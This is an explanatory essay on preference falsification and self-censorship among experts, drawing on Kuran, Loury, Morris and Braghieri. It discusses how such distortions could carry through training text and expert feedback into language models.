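# Preference falsification among experts and its effect on AI training data and feedback

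## Preference falsification and the route from expert opinion to a language model

Preference falsification means misrepresenting one's private preferences in public because of perceived social pressure. The economist Timur Kuran developed the concept to explain politics, but scientists, doctors and other specialists also work among people who can reward or punish them for what they say. Companies now train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on text written by experts and on judgments that experts are paid to give. If experts misrepresent their views in that text or those judgments, the models could learn the misrepresented views.

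An imaginary sleep researcher doubts that the drug her field's textbooks recommend for chronic insomnia does much after the first month, because the long trials were small and lost many of their patients. An editor asks her for a review article on treatments, and two of the people who will judge her next grant application built their careers on the drug. In the article, she describes the trials accurately and reports that the guidelines recommend the drug, but she leaves out her doubt. A year later, a company hires her to grade a language model's answers, and one question is whether the drug works in the long term. The model has produced two answers, a confident restatement of the textbook view and a cautious statement that the long-term evidence is thin. She thinks the cautious answer is better but grades the confident one higher, because the company keeps her name beside her grades and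 her signed article seems to support the confident answer.

### Where the concept comes from

Kuran coined the term in a 1987 article, "Chameleon Voters and Public Choice." He argued that a widely disliked policy can look popular when the issue is controversial enough to make people hide their dislike. In *Private and Public Preferences* (1990), he used the idea to criticize the theory of revealed preference, the assumption in economics that people's actions show what they want. A man who joins a riot against the government shows that he would rather riot than not, but this doesn't show that he wants a new government, since he may have joined only because staying on the sidelines looked dangerous. Similarly, the sleep researcher's grade shows which answer she would rather put on record as better, which may not be the one she thinks is better.

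Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) applied the distinction to the fall of the communist governments of Eastern Europe. His book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) gave the theory its general form, and Econlib's *the prevalence of preference falsification* quotes the central definition: "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference." Kuran defines a private preference as the one a person would express without social pressure, so nobody can observe it directly. Duffy and Lafky's *Living a Lie* (2018) calls this the main problem with studying preference falsification outside a laboratory. Their experiment avoids the problem by assigning preferences to the players of a game, so the experimenter knows what each player privately wants. Studies of working scientists can't assign preferences and must approximate the pressure-free condition, usually by promising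 anonymity.

Kuran also used "public opinion" to mean the distribution of the preferences people express, and "private opinion" to mean the distribution of the preferences they actually hold. Published text is a record of public opinion in this sense.

### Falsified, withheld and misjudged beliefs

The same distinction applies to beliefs as well as wants. An expert's private belief is what she would say if nobody could hold it against her, and her public statement is what she says or writes where others can attribute it to her. The gap between the two depends partly on her social-image concern, which is how much she cares about what listeners will infer about her from the statement.

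Readers mostly ask experts what is true and only sometimes what they want, so Kuran's related concept of knowledge falsification often describes expert testimony more precisely. It means misrepresenting what one knows or believes to be true, under the same kind of pressure. In his account, preference and knowledge falsification usually occur together, because a person who feigns support for a trade quota needs facts and arguments to make the pretense believable. The sleep researcher would have falsified her knowledge if she had written that the long-term evidence convinced her. Her grade is better described as preference falsification, because the company asked her which of two answers she preferred.

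In the article itself she practiced self-censorship, which means withholding a view without stating a false one. Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023), in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, count this as a form of scientific censorship. They include scholars who never pursue a controversial idea and therefore leave no data for others to interpret. Withholding a view can still give a false impression of it. Every sentence in the researcher's article is true, yet many readers will take a signed review that reports a recommendation without comment as an endorsement.

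Now suppose that half of her colleagues share the doubt and each of them thinks the others are convinced. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, a shared mistake about what the other members of a group privately think. It is a belief about other people, whereas falsification and self-censorship are actions. Floyd Allport described it in 1924 as the "impression of universality". Kuran credits Richard Schanck with coining the present term in 1932, though others trace it to a 1931 book by Allport and Daniel Katz.

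Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* that because nobody knows the full range of professors' beliefs on contested questions, scholars may underestimate how many colleagues agree with them, and so keep quiet or misstate their views. They also expect public scientific debate to underrepresent positions that draw social penalties. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* considers robots whose designers would teach them social norms by asking people which norms they favor. In a community subject to pluralistic ignorance, such a robot would keep following norms that many members would like to abandon.

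### What the terms leave out

If the sleep researcher sincerely believed in the drug and was wrong, her article would mislead readers, but it would not be falsification because she would have written what she believed. The doubt she hides may also be mistaken. A model that learned from fully candid experts would accurately reflect what they think, including their errors.

Politeness is harder to distinguish from preference falsification. Duffy and Lafky, following Kuran, say that preference falsification is unpleasant for the person who does it and comes from a wish to conform to what most others want or seem to want. White lies, which people tell with good intentions, lack the discomfort. Self-deception doesn't count because the preference a person shows is no different from the one he privately holds. But the wish to conform to a majority is too narrow a test for experts. The sleep researcher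 gave way to two senior people whose view may well be a minority one, and a single editor, employer or funder can exert the same pressure. "Perceived social pressure," from any source, describes her situation better.

Experts may also leave something out to protect third parties from the content, a motive that Clark and colleagues include in their 2023 taxonomy along with self-protection. A toxicologist who omits a detail because a poisoner could use it is not giving in to pressure. The motive determines whether a promise of anonymity would get the expert to disclose the belief. It might free the sleep researcher to speak, but it would not change what the toxicologist omits. In both cases, the information is missing from the text they leave behind.

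Most silence reveals nothing about an expert's views. The sleep researcher has published no opinion on earthquake prediction, but that doesn't suggest she is hiding one. Silence is informative only when an expert has formed a view within her competence and the occasion called for her to state it. Even then, she may have left it out because of a word limit or a lack of interest. Clark and colleagues similarly caution that a journal is not censoring a paper when it rejects it for failing to meet conventional standards. But criteria such as novelty, fit and even quality are open to interpretation. A reviewer can present distaste for a conclusion as a complaint about method, and an author with a weak paper can mistake a fair rejection for censorship. To tell these apart, an outsider would need to know how the same reviewer would have treated the same methods with the opposite result.

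### How a model learns from text and from ratings

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers called weights. Before training it, developers collect a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, and clean it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science on general-purpose AI, they remove duplicates, filter out harmful content and try to improve the representation of different topics and sources.

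Next, in pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This continues for weeks or months, over billions or trillions of examples. The error depends only on how well the model predicts what people wrote, not on whether they believed it.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, compares how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was." Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base gives George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about an Arizona senator, a gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms,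 then stops.

Post-training is the name for those later stages. Lambert divides them into three methods:

- Instruction fine-tuning repeats the next-token exercise on carefully written questions and answers, so that the model learns to respond in that form.
- Preference fine-tuning uses people's judgments about which of several responses is better. Its best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.
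- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives credit for answers that a program can check, chiefly in mathematics and coding.

Specialists can write example answers, rate or compare the model's answers, or draft rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring a response. This material is called expert feedback, and developers use it to test models as well as to train them.

A specialist cannot grade every answer that a model generates during training, so developers use a reward model to score them instead. They collect pairs of responses, record which response in each pair a rater preferred, and train the reward model to predict those preferences. It can then give a numerical score to any response, including those no person has seen. The language model generates a batch of answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make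 high-scoring answers more likely.

One grade from the sleep researcher would have little effect on the reward model. But if many comparisons resembled hers, the reward model could score a confident restatement of the textbook above a warranted caveat, even for drugs that none of the raters had considered. Lambert describes the reward as at best a proxy for what developers want, and warns that training can over-optimize it.

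Verifiable rewards narrow the problem. When a program checks whether code runs correctly, no grader's reputation depends on the result. Social pressure on experts can still matter for questions that no program can settle, such as whether a few small trials justify a recommendation.

It is less clear how the influence of ratings compares with that of text. The "superficial alignment hypothesis," which Lambert discusses and rejects, holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it a format for talking to users. If so, most of the harm would come from doubts missing from the literature, and distorted ratings would mostly affect style. Lambert objects that developers now devote a growing share of their computation to reinforcement learning, which changes much more than style. He allows that lighter post-training may mostly draw out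 what the base model already contains. In expert opinion, style and substance are in any case somewhat hard to separate. The two answers about the insomnia drug, for example, differ largely in their level of confidence, which is part of both.

### The links of the chain

The researcher's doubt could reach a model through her article or through her grade. The article has three links to pass and the grade has two:

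1. Belief to statement. The expert decides what to say under her own name.
2. Statement to corpus. Editors, publishers, websites and the developers' filters determine which statements end up in the training text, and in how many copies.
3. Corpus to model. Pretraining turns patterns in that text into weights.
4. Belief to rating. The expert decides which answer to mark as better, or what to put in a rubric, under instructions from the company that pays her.
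5. Rating to model. Developers use the feedback to adjust the model, directly or by way of a reward model.

At each step from expert opinion to a language model, one can ask whether what comes out differs from what goes in, whether the difference has a consistent direction, and whether it persists in the finished model.

A gap between what experts believe and what they say can be fairly harmless if it doesn't favor one view. Imagine 100 specialists, of whom 40 doubt the drug and 60 trust it. If all 60 believers publish their view but only 10 of the doubters do, one in seven published opinions is a doubt. If the other 30 doubters endorsed the drug instead of keeping silent, the share would fall to one in ten. But if a quarter of each camp published and everyone else kept silent, 10 of the 25 published opinions would be doubts, which matches the true 40 percent even though 75 specialists were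 silent rather than 30. The three cases differ in their reporting rates, which are the shares of people holding a belief who state it, stay silent or state the opposite.

A gap between what experts think and what they say publicly may not carry through to the model unchanged, because later steps can close it or widen it. A doubt that is absent from signed reviews may appear in anonymous forum posts, and a corpus drawn from the internet can contain both, though a filter that favors authoritative sources might discard the posts. The researcher's article still gives the size of the trials and the number of patients who dropped out. A careful reader could work out her conclusion from these figures, and perhaps a model could too. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher," and a slant in the teacher's answers could pass to the student without further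 input from experts.

The first link in the chain from expert opinion to a language model is easier to study than the later ones, because researchers can survey experts anonymously and compare the results with what those experts publish. The later links are largely inside companies, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know little about how developers build and evaluate most of the advanced models. Even with full access, directly testing whether preference falsification survives into a model would require two models that were identical except that the experts behind one of them had written and graded as they believed.

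## Why experts misstate or withhold their beliefs

Hiding a doubt usually bothers an expert, because she wants people to know the truth and doesn't want to feel like a fraud. Economists have modeled what a speaker stands to gain and lose to explain why she might hide it anyway. Their models show when misstating a belief makes sense for the speaker, but they don't estimate how many experts do it.

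### What a speaker weighs

In Kuran's account, a speaker weighs intrinsic, reputational and expressive utility, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein lists them in his New Republic review of *Private Truths, Public Lies*. Intrinsic utility is the value to the speaker of the outcome, such as a treatment guideline that gets the evidence right. Reputational utility comes from how other people reward or punish the statement. Expressive utility is the satisfaction of saying what one thinks.

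Suppose the sleep researcher would gain 1,000 units of satisfaction from a corrected guideline. Many people and papers influence the guideline, so a candid article would raise the chance of a correction by only one in a thousand, which is worth 1 unit to her. She would gain another 3 from saying what she thinks, but lose 5 by offending the two people who will judge her grant application, whether or not the guideline changes. She keeps quiet, even though she cares far more about the guideline than about the grant. If she were writing the guideline alone, candor would be worth hundreds of units and the grant would hardly affect her decision.

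Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, a paper on why revolutions take people by surprise, treats one person's effect on the outcome as so small that he leaves it out of the formula. A person who privately prefers x and publicly declares y gets

V = R(y) + N(y | x).

R is the reputational payoff, and it grows with the share of society that publicly backs the same position, because supporters give one another company, help and a sense of importance. N is the payoff from integrity, which shrinks as the declared position moves away from the private one. People with the strongest private views therefore resist pressure longest, since they lose the most from N by pretending.

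Kuran's formula leaves out a person's influence on the outcome, so it fits a large country better than a small specialty. One of ten authorities on a rare disease can change what doctors do, so her calculation should include that influence. For simplicity, Kuran also assumes that everyone publicly sides with one of two parties, but an expert can hedge or say nothing. Silence probably compromises her integrity less than a false endorsement does, so we would expect experts to withhold their beliefs more often than they lie about them.

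Sunstein objects to treating private views as true and public views as false. People absorb their private opinions from families, neighbors and public debate, and their public statements sometimes express what they think is right after reflection. An expert's private hunch may be less careful than the judgment she is willing to sign. Social pressure can also change the private belief itself. Sunstein recounts Kuran's argument that people may adjust their beliefs to escape the discomfort of disagreeing with everyone, and that an objection nobody voices eventually stops occurring to anyone. A student who learned about insomnia only from reviews like the sleep researcher's might never develop any doubts.

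### Ten experts who share a doubt

Each expert who speaks out reduces the harm to the next one's reputation, because that harm depends on how many others have already spoken. An expert's threshold is the share of colleagues who must speak out before she will.

Suppose ten experts all privately doubt a claim, and each will publish that doubt only once a certain share of the ten has done so. Their thresholds are 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90 percent. The expert with a threshold of zero publishes first. One in ten has now published, which is enough for the expert at 10 percent. That makes two in ten, which is enough for the expert at 20 percent, and so on until all ten have published.

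Now suppose the colleague with the 10 percent threshold is up for promotion and becomes slightly more cautious, which raises her threshold to 20 percent. The expert at zero still publishes, but everyone else's threshold is now above 10 percent, so the other nine stay silent. The average threshold rises from 45 to 46 percent, and the number of published doubts falls from ten to one.

Suppose ten experts all privately reject a claim. If all ten said so in print, a reader would conclude that the field had rejected it, but if only one did, the reader would find a lone dissenter who looks like a crank. If the other nine also repeated the claim in passing, as people do in the introductions to papers, the literature would favor it nine to one, though none of the ten believed it.

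Private opinion can also change a lot without any visible effect. In one of Kuran's worked examples, a fifth of the population comes to oppose the government as strongly as possible in private, but public support stays unanimous because nobody gains by being the first to dissent. Similarly, a failed drug trial could turn mild doubters into firm ones without leading to a single new critical article. When public opinion does change, it can change abruptly, as it did in the revolutions that Kuran analyzed in *Now out of Never*.

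The outcome in this example is probably more sensitive to small differences in thresholds than it would be in most real groups. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model, on which such examples rest, and found that a little randomness in individual behavior can reduce this sensitivity. If any of the nine silent experts lets the doubt slip, two of the ten have spoken, and the rest follow in turn. If each of the nine has a 5 percent chance of doing so in any year, the chance that at least one does is 37 percent in the first year and about 90 percent within five. A silence that depends on one person's threshold may therefore not last long, unless colleagues overlook the slip or punish whoever made it to deter others.

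### What listeners infer about the speaker

Colleagues may penalize someone for doubting a sleeping pill because of what they think the doubt reveals about that person. In *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse* (1994), the economist Glenn Loury argues that listeners treat a statement as evidence about the speaker's values, and ask "What type of person would say such a thing?" before they ask whether the argument is any good. He considers this a sensible defense, because listeners cannot check everything they hear, and a speaker who shares their aims has less reason to manipulate them.

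His argument has three steps. The people most loyal to a community's values also tend to be the ones who most want to stay in good standing with it. The community excludes people whose speech offends those values. Someone who speaks offensively anyway is therefore more likely than average to be disloyal, and a listener who knows nothing else about the speaker is right to think so.

Suppose that activists who oppose all psychiatric drugs have long attacked the insomnia drug. Of 100 sleep researchers, 10 share the activists' view on principle and the other 90 think medication has its place. All 10 opponents doubt the drug, and so do 30 of the 90 moderates. If every doubter speaks, a quarter of them are opponents of medication. Colleagues then start to shun doubters because they suspect them of opposing all medication. To protect their standing, 27 of the 30 moderates go quiet, while the opponents,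 who care less about their standing, keep speaking. Now 10 of the 13 doubters who still speak are opponents. The colleagues' suspicion is now usually right, which gives the last three moderates a stronger reason to stop.

Loury's main academic example is the 1980s campaign for American universities to sell their shares in companies that did business in South Africa. Some university presidents who opposed apartheid thought selling was unwise. In his telling, the presidents most committed to fighting racism were also the most worried about looking indifferent to it, so they gave in early. The remaining open resistance came increasingly from people with weaker records on the issue, and resisting came to signal a lack of commitment. Loury calls this account plausible but gives no count of presidents, and he names several prominent liberals who openly opposed the policy.

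A speaker can't easily escape the inference by announcing good intentions. Loury points to the phrase "Some of my best friends are...", which listeners now take as a sign that a prejudiced remark is coming. If the sleep researcher assured readers in her review that she had nothing against medication, it might have a similar effect. Loury's later essay, *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*, describes public discourse as subject to coordination failure. If all 30 moderates voiced the doubt at once, they could restore its innocent meaning, but none of them gains by going first.

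### How an unbiased adviser comes to lie

Kuran's speaker misstates her belief to protect her reputation, partly because her statement has so little effect. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) describes an adviser whose statement does matter, because she is the decision maker's only source of information. She wants exactly what the decision maker wants and faces no punishment, but she may still lie so that the decision maker will believe her next time.

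The model also applies to the insomnia drug. A health official must decide how tightly to restrict it, and the right decision depends on whether its effect lasts or fades after the first month, which are equally likely. An adviser has evidence that is correct 75 percent of the time, and she tells the official either "it lasts" or "it fades." The official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she is unbiased and a 50 percent chance that she wants sleeping pills restricted regardless. After the decision, everyone learns whether the effect lasts, and the official revises his opinion of her. She then advises him on a different drug, for the last time.

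Morris solves the game backward, starting from the last decision. At that point the adviser no longer has a reason to protect her reputation, so an unbiased adviser reports what her evidence indicates and a biased one says "it fades" regardless of the evidence. If the official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that his adviser is unbiased, he takes "it fades" to mean a 58 percent chance that the effect fades. If he were certain she was unbiased, he would put it at 75 percent. An unbiased adviser therefore wants him to trust her, solely so that he will give her good advice its full weight.

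If unbiased advisers tell the truth in the first decision, biased advisers who care equally about both decisions still say "it fades" every time. An official who hears "it lasts" can therefore be certain that his adviser is unbiased. When the effect does fade, all biased advisers and three-quarters of unbiased ones will have said "it fades". Hearing this from an unbiased adviser lowers his trust in her from 50 to 43 percent, even though she was honest and correct. If he hears "it fades" and the effect lasts, his trust falls to 20 percent.

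If an unbiased adviser's evidence points to fading, telling the truth would improve the present decision, but lying would earn her complete trust for the next one. With these numbers, Morris's formulas imply that she stops reliably telling the truth once the later decision matters to her about twelve times as much as the present one. A seat on the next guideline committee could easily matter to her more than twelve times as much as a single paragraph in a review article.

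Past that point, lying creates more reason to lie. When unbiased advisers sometimes say "it lasts" against their evidence, a larger share of the people who say "it fades" are biased, so saying "it fades" damages an adviser's reputation more. "It lasts" also becomes less informative, and the official reacts to it less, so saying it falsely does less harm to the present decision. Biased advisers have less reason to say "it fades" too, because it loses them more trust and persuades the official less. Morris proves that if the later decision matters enough, the advice in the first round conveys no information. The official learns nothing about the drug or about the adviser, even though the unbiased adviser was trying to distinguish herself from a biased one.

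Information is lost in this way only when the present question matters little compared with future ones, so each loss is small. But a literature consists largely of small questions, and if thousands of specialists each leave out one minor doubt, the literature could become considerably less informative.

Concern for reputation also has benefits in the model, since it can lead a biased adviser to tell the truth some of the time and can help the official learn whom to trust. Morris finds that these gains may outweigh the loss from honest advisers who shade their advice. His official also understands how the advisers' incentives shape their advice and discounts it accordingly, so he is less informed but not misled on average. The economist Luca Braghieri later used a model and an experiment to examine whether real audiences make this adjustment.

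### Contrarians and punishers

In Morris's model, an unbiased adviser lies only toward the respectable side. *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2014) shows that she may also lie toward the unpopular side, so an unpopular opinion is not always a sign of honesty. The paper adds a third round of advice and a third type of adviser, who always reports the truth. A biased adviser now has a reason to imitate this truthful type early on, by admitting that a drug's effect lasts when it does. If biased advisers are eager enough to do this, saying "it lasts" no longer sets an unbiased adviser apart from them, and she may falsely say "it fades" to distinguish herself. This kind of lie can't occur in a two-round game, where an adviser has only one chance to build a reputation.

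This result shows that reputation can reward false dissent, but not how often it does. The conditions it assumes are rather special. Academics probably have simpler reasons to be contrary, since a surprising claim attracts attention and can make its author look clever. Chen and Ishida cite earlier models in which talented people move against the crowd to show their competence. Sunstein adds that some people enjoy defying convention and experience the disapproval as a benefit, which he thinks Kuran neglects. If these motives are common, giving extra weight to unpopular opinions would be a poor way to correct for self-censorship, because some of those opinions are insincere too.

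These accounts also don't explain why anyone punishes a dissenter, since attacking a colleague takes effort and makes enemies. *Cancel Culture and Social Learning* (Marinovic, Cianciaruso and Guttman, 2022) models an audience that can attack, or "cancel," speakers who challenge established beliefs. In the model, attacks and self-censorship arise only if there is some chance that a listener directly benefits from attacking. Given that chance, even listeners who lose by attacking will do it to gain a reputation for toughness, which deters later dissenters. A profession may therefore punish dissent even if few of its members enjoy denouncing colleagues, provided that others have a reason to look like those few. The paper also finds that more information sometimes gets through when the speaker and audience disagree more.

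A reputation for toughness may help explain a case that Loury admits does not quite fit his theory. In 1988 Philipp Jenninger, the president of the West German parliament, gave a speech on the fiftieth anniversary of the Kristallnacht pogrom in which he bluntly described how ordinary Germans had admired Hitler. Nobody accused Jenninger of antisemitism, and he had a long record of opposing Nazism, but he had to resign. If listeners punish speakers only for the values their statements reveal, his record should have protected him. Loury suggests that some of the audience knew what Jenninger believed but thought they had to punish him anyway, or real neo-Nazis would feel freer to speak.

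### The motives scientists give

The speakers in these models protect their own standing or influence. Scientists who discourage their own or others' research often describe their motives as less selfish. The 2023 taxonomy of motives by Clark and colleagues includes protecting oneself, protecting third parties, being kind to the colleague who would bear the consequences, wanting to look virtuous and wanting to punish.

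Benevolent pressure to stay silent often comes as a warning from a mentor or department head. The economist Roland Fryer, who found no racial differences in police shootings, recalled colleagues telling him, "Don't publish this. You'll ruin your career." Clark, al-Gharbi and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Darlow and Gray*, cite his account as a case of informal censorship that he overcame. People who give such warnings may not dislike the finding themselves. Their warnings lead the listener to expect a harsher penalty and make her less willing to speak, even if they are wrong about the penalty.

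The wish to protect vulnerable groups is old. In a 1948 survey that Clark and colleagues describe, 17 percent of male and 25 percent of female clinical and abnormal psychologists wanted Alfred Kinsey's research on sexuality censored, and some worried about its effect on "the young, the suggestible, the weak." More recently, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free-speech group, recorded 64 cases between 2000 and mid-2023 in which scholars targeted a peer over scholarship. Nearly all involved concerns about harm. But accusers in a public dispute have every reason to give their most respectable motive, so these cases are weak evidence of why experts privately leave things out.

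A scientist who withholds a finding to prevent harm is responding to what Kuran calls intrinsic utility. If she alone has the finding, his argument that one person's statement hardly affects the outcome doesn't apply, because nobody will hear of it unless she speaks. Job security gives her no reason to disclose it. She could still be wrong about the harm. Clark and colleagues cite evidence that people overestimate the harmful effects of research and underestimate the helpful ones, though they add that few studies have checked whether predicted harms occur. Ben Darlow and Ben Gray replied that restraint is warranted where research could hurt a community, and that involving the community would make restraint unnecessary. Clark and colleagues answered that nobody has enough data on harms and benefits to settle the matter.

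### Tenure, peer review and signed work

Tenure changes only some of the incentives in these models. It makes professors hard to fire, but Clark and colleagues point out that it gives little protection against other penalties, such as ostracism, and that a growing share of academics don't have it. Morris's mechanism requires no penalty. A tenured professor who wants the health ministry to keep listening to her has the same reason to shade her advice as an untenured one, and perhaps more if the ministry consults her more often. It is therefore not surprising that surveys suggest tenure makes little difference to how freely professors speak.

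When work is signed, listeners can draw inferences about the speaker, but they can also consult the speaker's record. Loury observes that some speakers have "natural cover," as Richard Nixon's long history of anti-communism allowed him to open relations with China. In Morris's model, too, an adviser whom the official already trusts almost completely has little to lose from one suspect statement. A psychiatrist who spent twenty years developing sleeping pills could probably question them more safely than a newcomer. Jenninger's case suggests that this protection has limits.

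The models also require that the audience suspect experts of bias in a known direction. On many technical questions, such as which of two statistical methods converges faster, neither answer makes anyone wonder about the author's values, so Morris's mechanism does not apply. On other questions, either answer can raise suspicion. A doctor who praises a drug may look bought by its manufacturer, and one who criticizes it may look hostile to medicine. Morris notes that when advisers might be biased in either direction and can give graded answers, their statements tend to cluster in the middle. The literature would then obscure the strength of experts' views and seem more cautious than the experts are.

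Peer review matters mainly because it demands evidence that others can check. Morris assumes that the adviser's information is "soft," meaning she can't prove she has good reasons for her judgment. If she could show afterward what evidence she had seen, concern for her reputation could keep her honest. Data, methods and dropout rates are much easier to verify than an overall opinion, so reviewers can catch an author who misreports them, but not one who misreports how convinced she is. Peer review can still distort which verifiable results are published, if authors don't submit findings they expect reviewers to dislike.

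Reviewers' reports are mostly soft information. One of Morris's examples is a journal editor who wants to reward quality but can't tell whether a favorable referee admires the paper or shares its ideology. An unbiased referee who wants the editor to keep trusting her may therefore underrate a good paper from a camp that the editor suspects her of favoring. Anonymity doesn't remove this incentive, because it hides her from the paper's author but not from the editor. The editor could weaken the incentive by rewarding referees whose judgments later proved right, but Morris observes that editors typically don't.

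## How much an informed reader can infer from distorted statements

Experts who distort their stated views don't necessarily mislead a reader who knows how they do it. Suppose sleep researchers publish numerical ratings of their confidence that an insomnia drug keeps working, and each adds two points to her private rating. A reader who knows this can subtract the two points and recover each private rating exactly. People read letters of recommendation in roughly this way, taking faint praise as a bad sign.

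Now suppose that half of the researchers add two points and the others add nothing. A published 7 could then reflect a private view of either 7 or 5. If the two are equally common, the reader's best guess is 6, which is right on average but one point off for each researcher. The average exaggeration has dropped from two points to one, yet the reader has learned less. Distortion is the gap between private and public views. Loss of information is the part of the private views that even a well-informed reader can't recover, and it doesn't have to rise or fall with distortion.

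### Speakers who care about their image to different degrees

Braghieri (2024), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, makes this distinction precise with a model of a speaker who has two private characteristics. One is her position on an issue. The other is her susceptibility, which is her social-image concern relative to her dislike of misrepresenting herself. She chooses the statement that gives her the highest value of

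susceptibility × sensitivity × reach × inferred position − cost of misrepresentation.

Sensitivity is how touchy the topic is in her surroundings, and reach is the share of the relevant audience that she expects to hear her statement. Both run from 0 to 1. The inferred position is the position listeners will attribute to her on average, with higher numbers for more acceptable positions. The cost is zero if she tells the truth and rises as her statement moves away from it.

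Suppose the most image-conscious speaker has a susceptibility of 10, and a statement one step away from the truth lowers any speaker's utility by 6. If listeners take her at her word, seeming one step more acceptable raises her utility by 10 × sensitivity × reach. On a topic with a sensitivity of 0.9, the gain is 4.5 if half of the audience will hear about it, so even she tells the truth. If 80 percent will hear about it, the gain is 7.2, and she has reason to misreport. Braghieri proves that the model always has a threshold of this kind, above which some speakers misreport, always toward the more acceptable side, and below which everyone is truthful. An expert could therefore tell the truth in a seminar but misreport her view in a newspaper without having changed her mind.

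How much listeners can recover depends on whether speakers differ in susceptibility. If everyone is equally susceptible, they may all inflate their statements by the same amount, which listeners can then subtract, as with the two points in the first example. This outcome is somewhat fragile. It needs room at the top of the scale, because a researcher who privately holds a 9 and one who holds a 10 can't both add two points. The outcome also fails a standard test that game theorists use to rule out implausible outcomes, unless some listeners take statements at face value.

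Braghieri shows that if people's susceptibility to image concerns varies widely, any misreporting destroys information, because listeners can't distinguish a candid speaker who holds the acceptable view from an image-conscious one who is pretending to. He calls this scrambling, and contrasts it with pooling, in which people with different views converge on the same acceptable statement. In Morris's model of the biased adviser, the information loss comes from pooling. Scrambling is probably harder for an outsider to notice. Pooling can produce a suspicious unanimity, whereas a scrambled literature still contains a range of opinions and looks like ordinary disagreement, even though some authors are stating views they don't hold.

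Social pressure can even add information, in an extension of the model where people use the same words to mean different things. In Braghieri's extreme case, speakers with different views all describe them in identical words, so their honest statements reveal nothing. Pressure then leads some speakers to use other words, which distinguishes them from the rest. This effect requires a lot of initial confusion about what words mean, and specialists who share a technical vocabulary probably have less of it than most people. But because the effect is possible, theory alone can't establish whether pressure makes a body of statements less informative, and Braghieri treats the question as empirical.

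### Two measures of information

To compare bodies of statements, Braghieri uses an ordering that the statistician David Blackwell introduced in the 1950s. In Blackwell's sense, one source is more informative than another if everyone who has to make a decision would do at least as well with the first source, whatever they believed beforehand and whatever they stand to gain or lose. Equivalently, someone who had the first source could simulate the second by adding noise to it. For example, someone with a file of experts' private ratings could produce a convincing file of public ones by raising some of them at random, but couldn't recover the private ratings from the public file alone. Many pairs of sources fail this test in both directions, so neither counts as more informative.

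Mutual information gives a number instead of a ranking. It is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, usually measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Suppose that half of all sleep researchers doubt the drug. If everyone is honest, each researcher's statement carries one bit of information about her belief. If half of the doubters endorse the drug instead, a statement of doubt still proves that the researcher doubts the drug, but a third of the endorsements now come from doubters. The average statement then carries only 0.31 bits, so lying by a quarter of the researchers removes more than two-thirds of the information.

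If every doubter endorsed the drug and every believer attacked it, each statement would again carry a full bit of information, at least for a reader who knew about the reversal. Mutual information measures the most a reader could learn from a statement, and actual readers may learn less.

### The student experiment

Braghieri tested the model on 1,699 undergraduates at the University of California's Santa Barbara and San Diego campuses, in three waves between 2019 and 2023. They gave opinions on campus politics rather than writing as experts on their own subjects. Each student rated, from 0 to 10, their agreement with statements such as "The U.S. government should provide reparations for slavery." Students in the private condition read a promise of complete anonymity. Those in the public condition read that about 200 other students would see their individual answers and that the laboratory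 already had everyone's name on file. In San Diego, the screen then displayed the student's name.

Students in the public condition gave answers closer to the end of the scale that their campus considered acceptable. In Braghieri's 2021 draft, which used only the first wave, the shift was 0.24 standard deviations. In the published data from all three waves, it was about 0.13, which is only just statistically significant by the usual standard. A shift of that size would move a student from the middle of the private distribution to roughly the 55th percentile. On single statements, public answers were 0.1 to 0.3 points higher out of 10. Answers about tariffs, school uniforms and other topics that are not very socially sensitive hardly changed.

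The shift came mostly from students who identified as independents or Republicans. Braghieri did not find a larger difference between the groups on statements where more Democrats had already given the most acceptable answer in private. This is evidence against the explanation that Democrats moved less only because many of them were already at the end of the scale.

Braghieri couldn't observe what students really thought, so he measured the loss of information by comparing their statements with facts that should correlate with their private views. These included their party identification and a donation decision. Before students in San Diego learned whether their answers would be public, each decided how much of a possible $100 prize to give to Athlete Ally, a group that campaigns for transgender women's inclusion in women's sports. Braghieri proves that, within his model, statements that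 are less informative about private positions are also less informative about anything that depends on those positions.

He then fitted one statistical model to the private answers and another to the public answers to predict party and donations. The public-answer model stands in for a reader who understands the distortion, because it was fitted to how public answers relate to the facts in that group, but it still predicted less accurately. Given one Democrat and one other student at random, the private-answer model identified the Democrat 82 percent of the time and the public-answer model 75 percent. For telling donors from non-donors, the figures were 83 and 73 percent. On the uncontroversial topics, the two conditions did not differ reliably.

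Measured as mutual information, the loss was larger, at 30 to 50 percent according to Orlando's *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, a summary from Braghieri's university of the published paper. An average shift of 0.13 standard deviations can accompany a loss this large because many students didn't move, while those who did made themselves resemble the Democrats and so blurred the differences that the predictions relied on. Even if a survey found only a small average gap between experts' public and private views, their public statements could therefore be much less informative than their private ones.

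The percentages shouldn't be applied to experts. The students rated each statement with a single number, and they had little at stake professionally and no evidence to present. An expert's article includes data and reasons, which could make her harder to misread. She also deals for decades with editors and funders who know her by name, which could make her more careful than an undergraduate filling in an online form.

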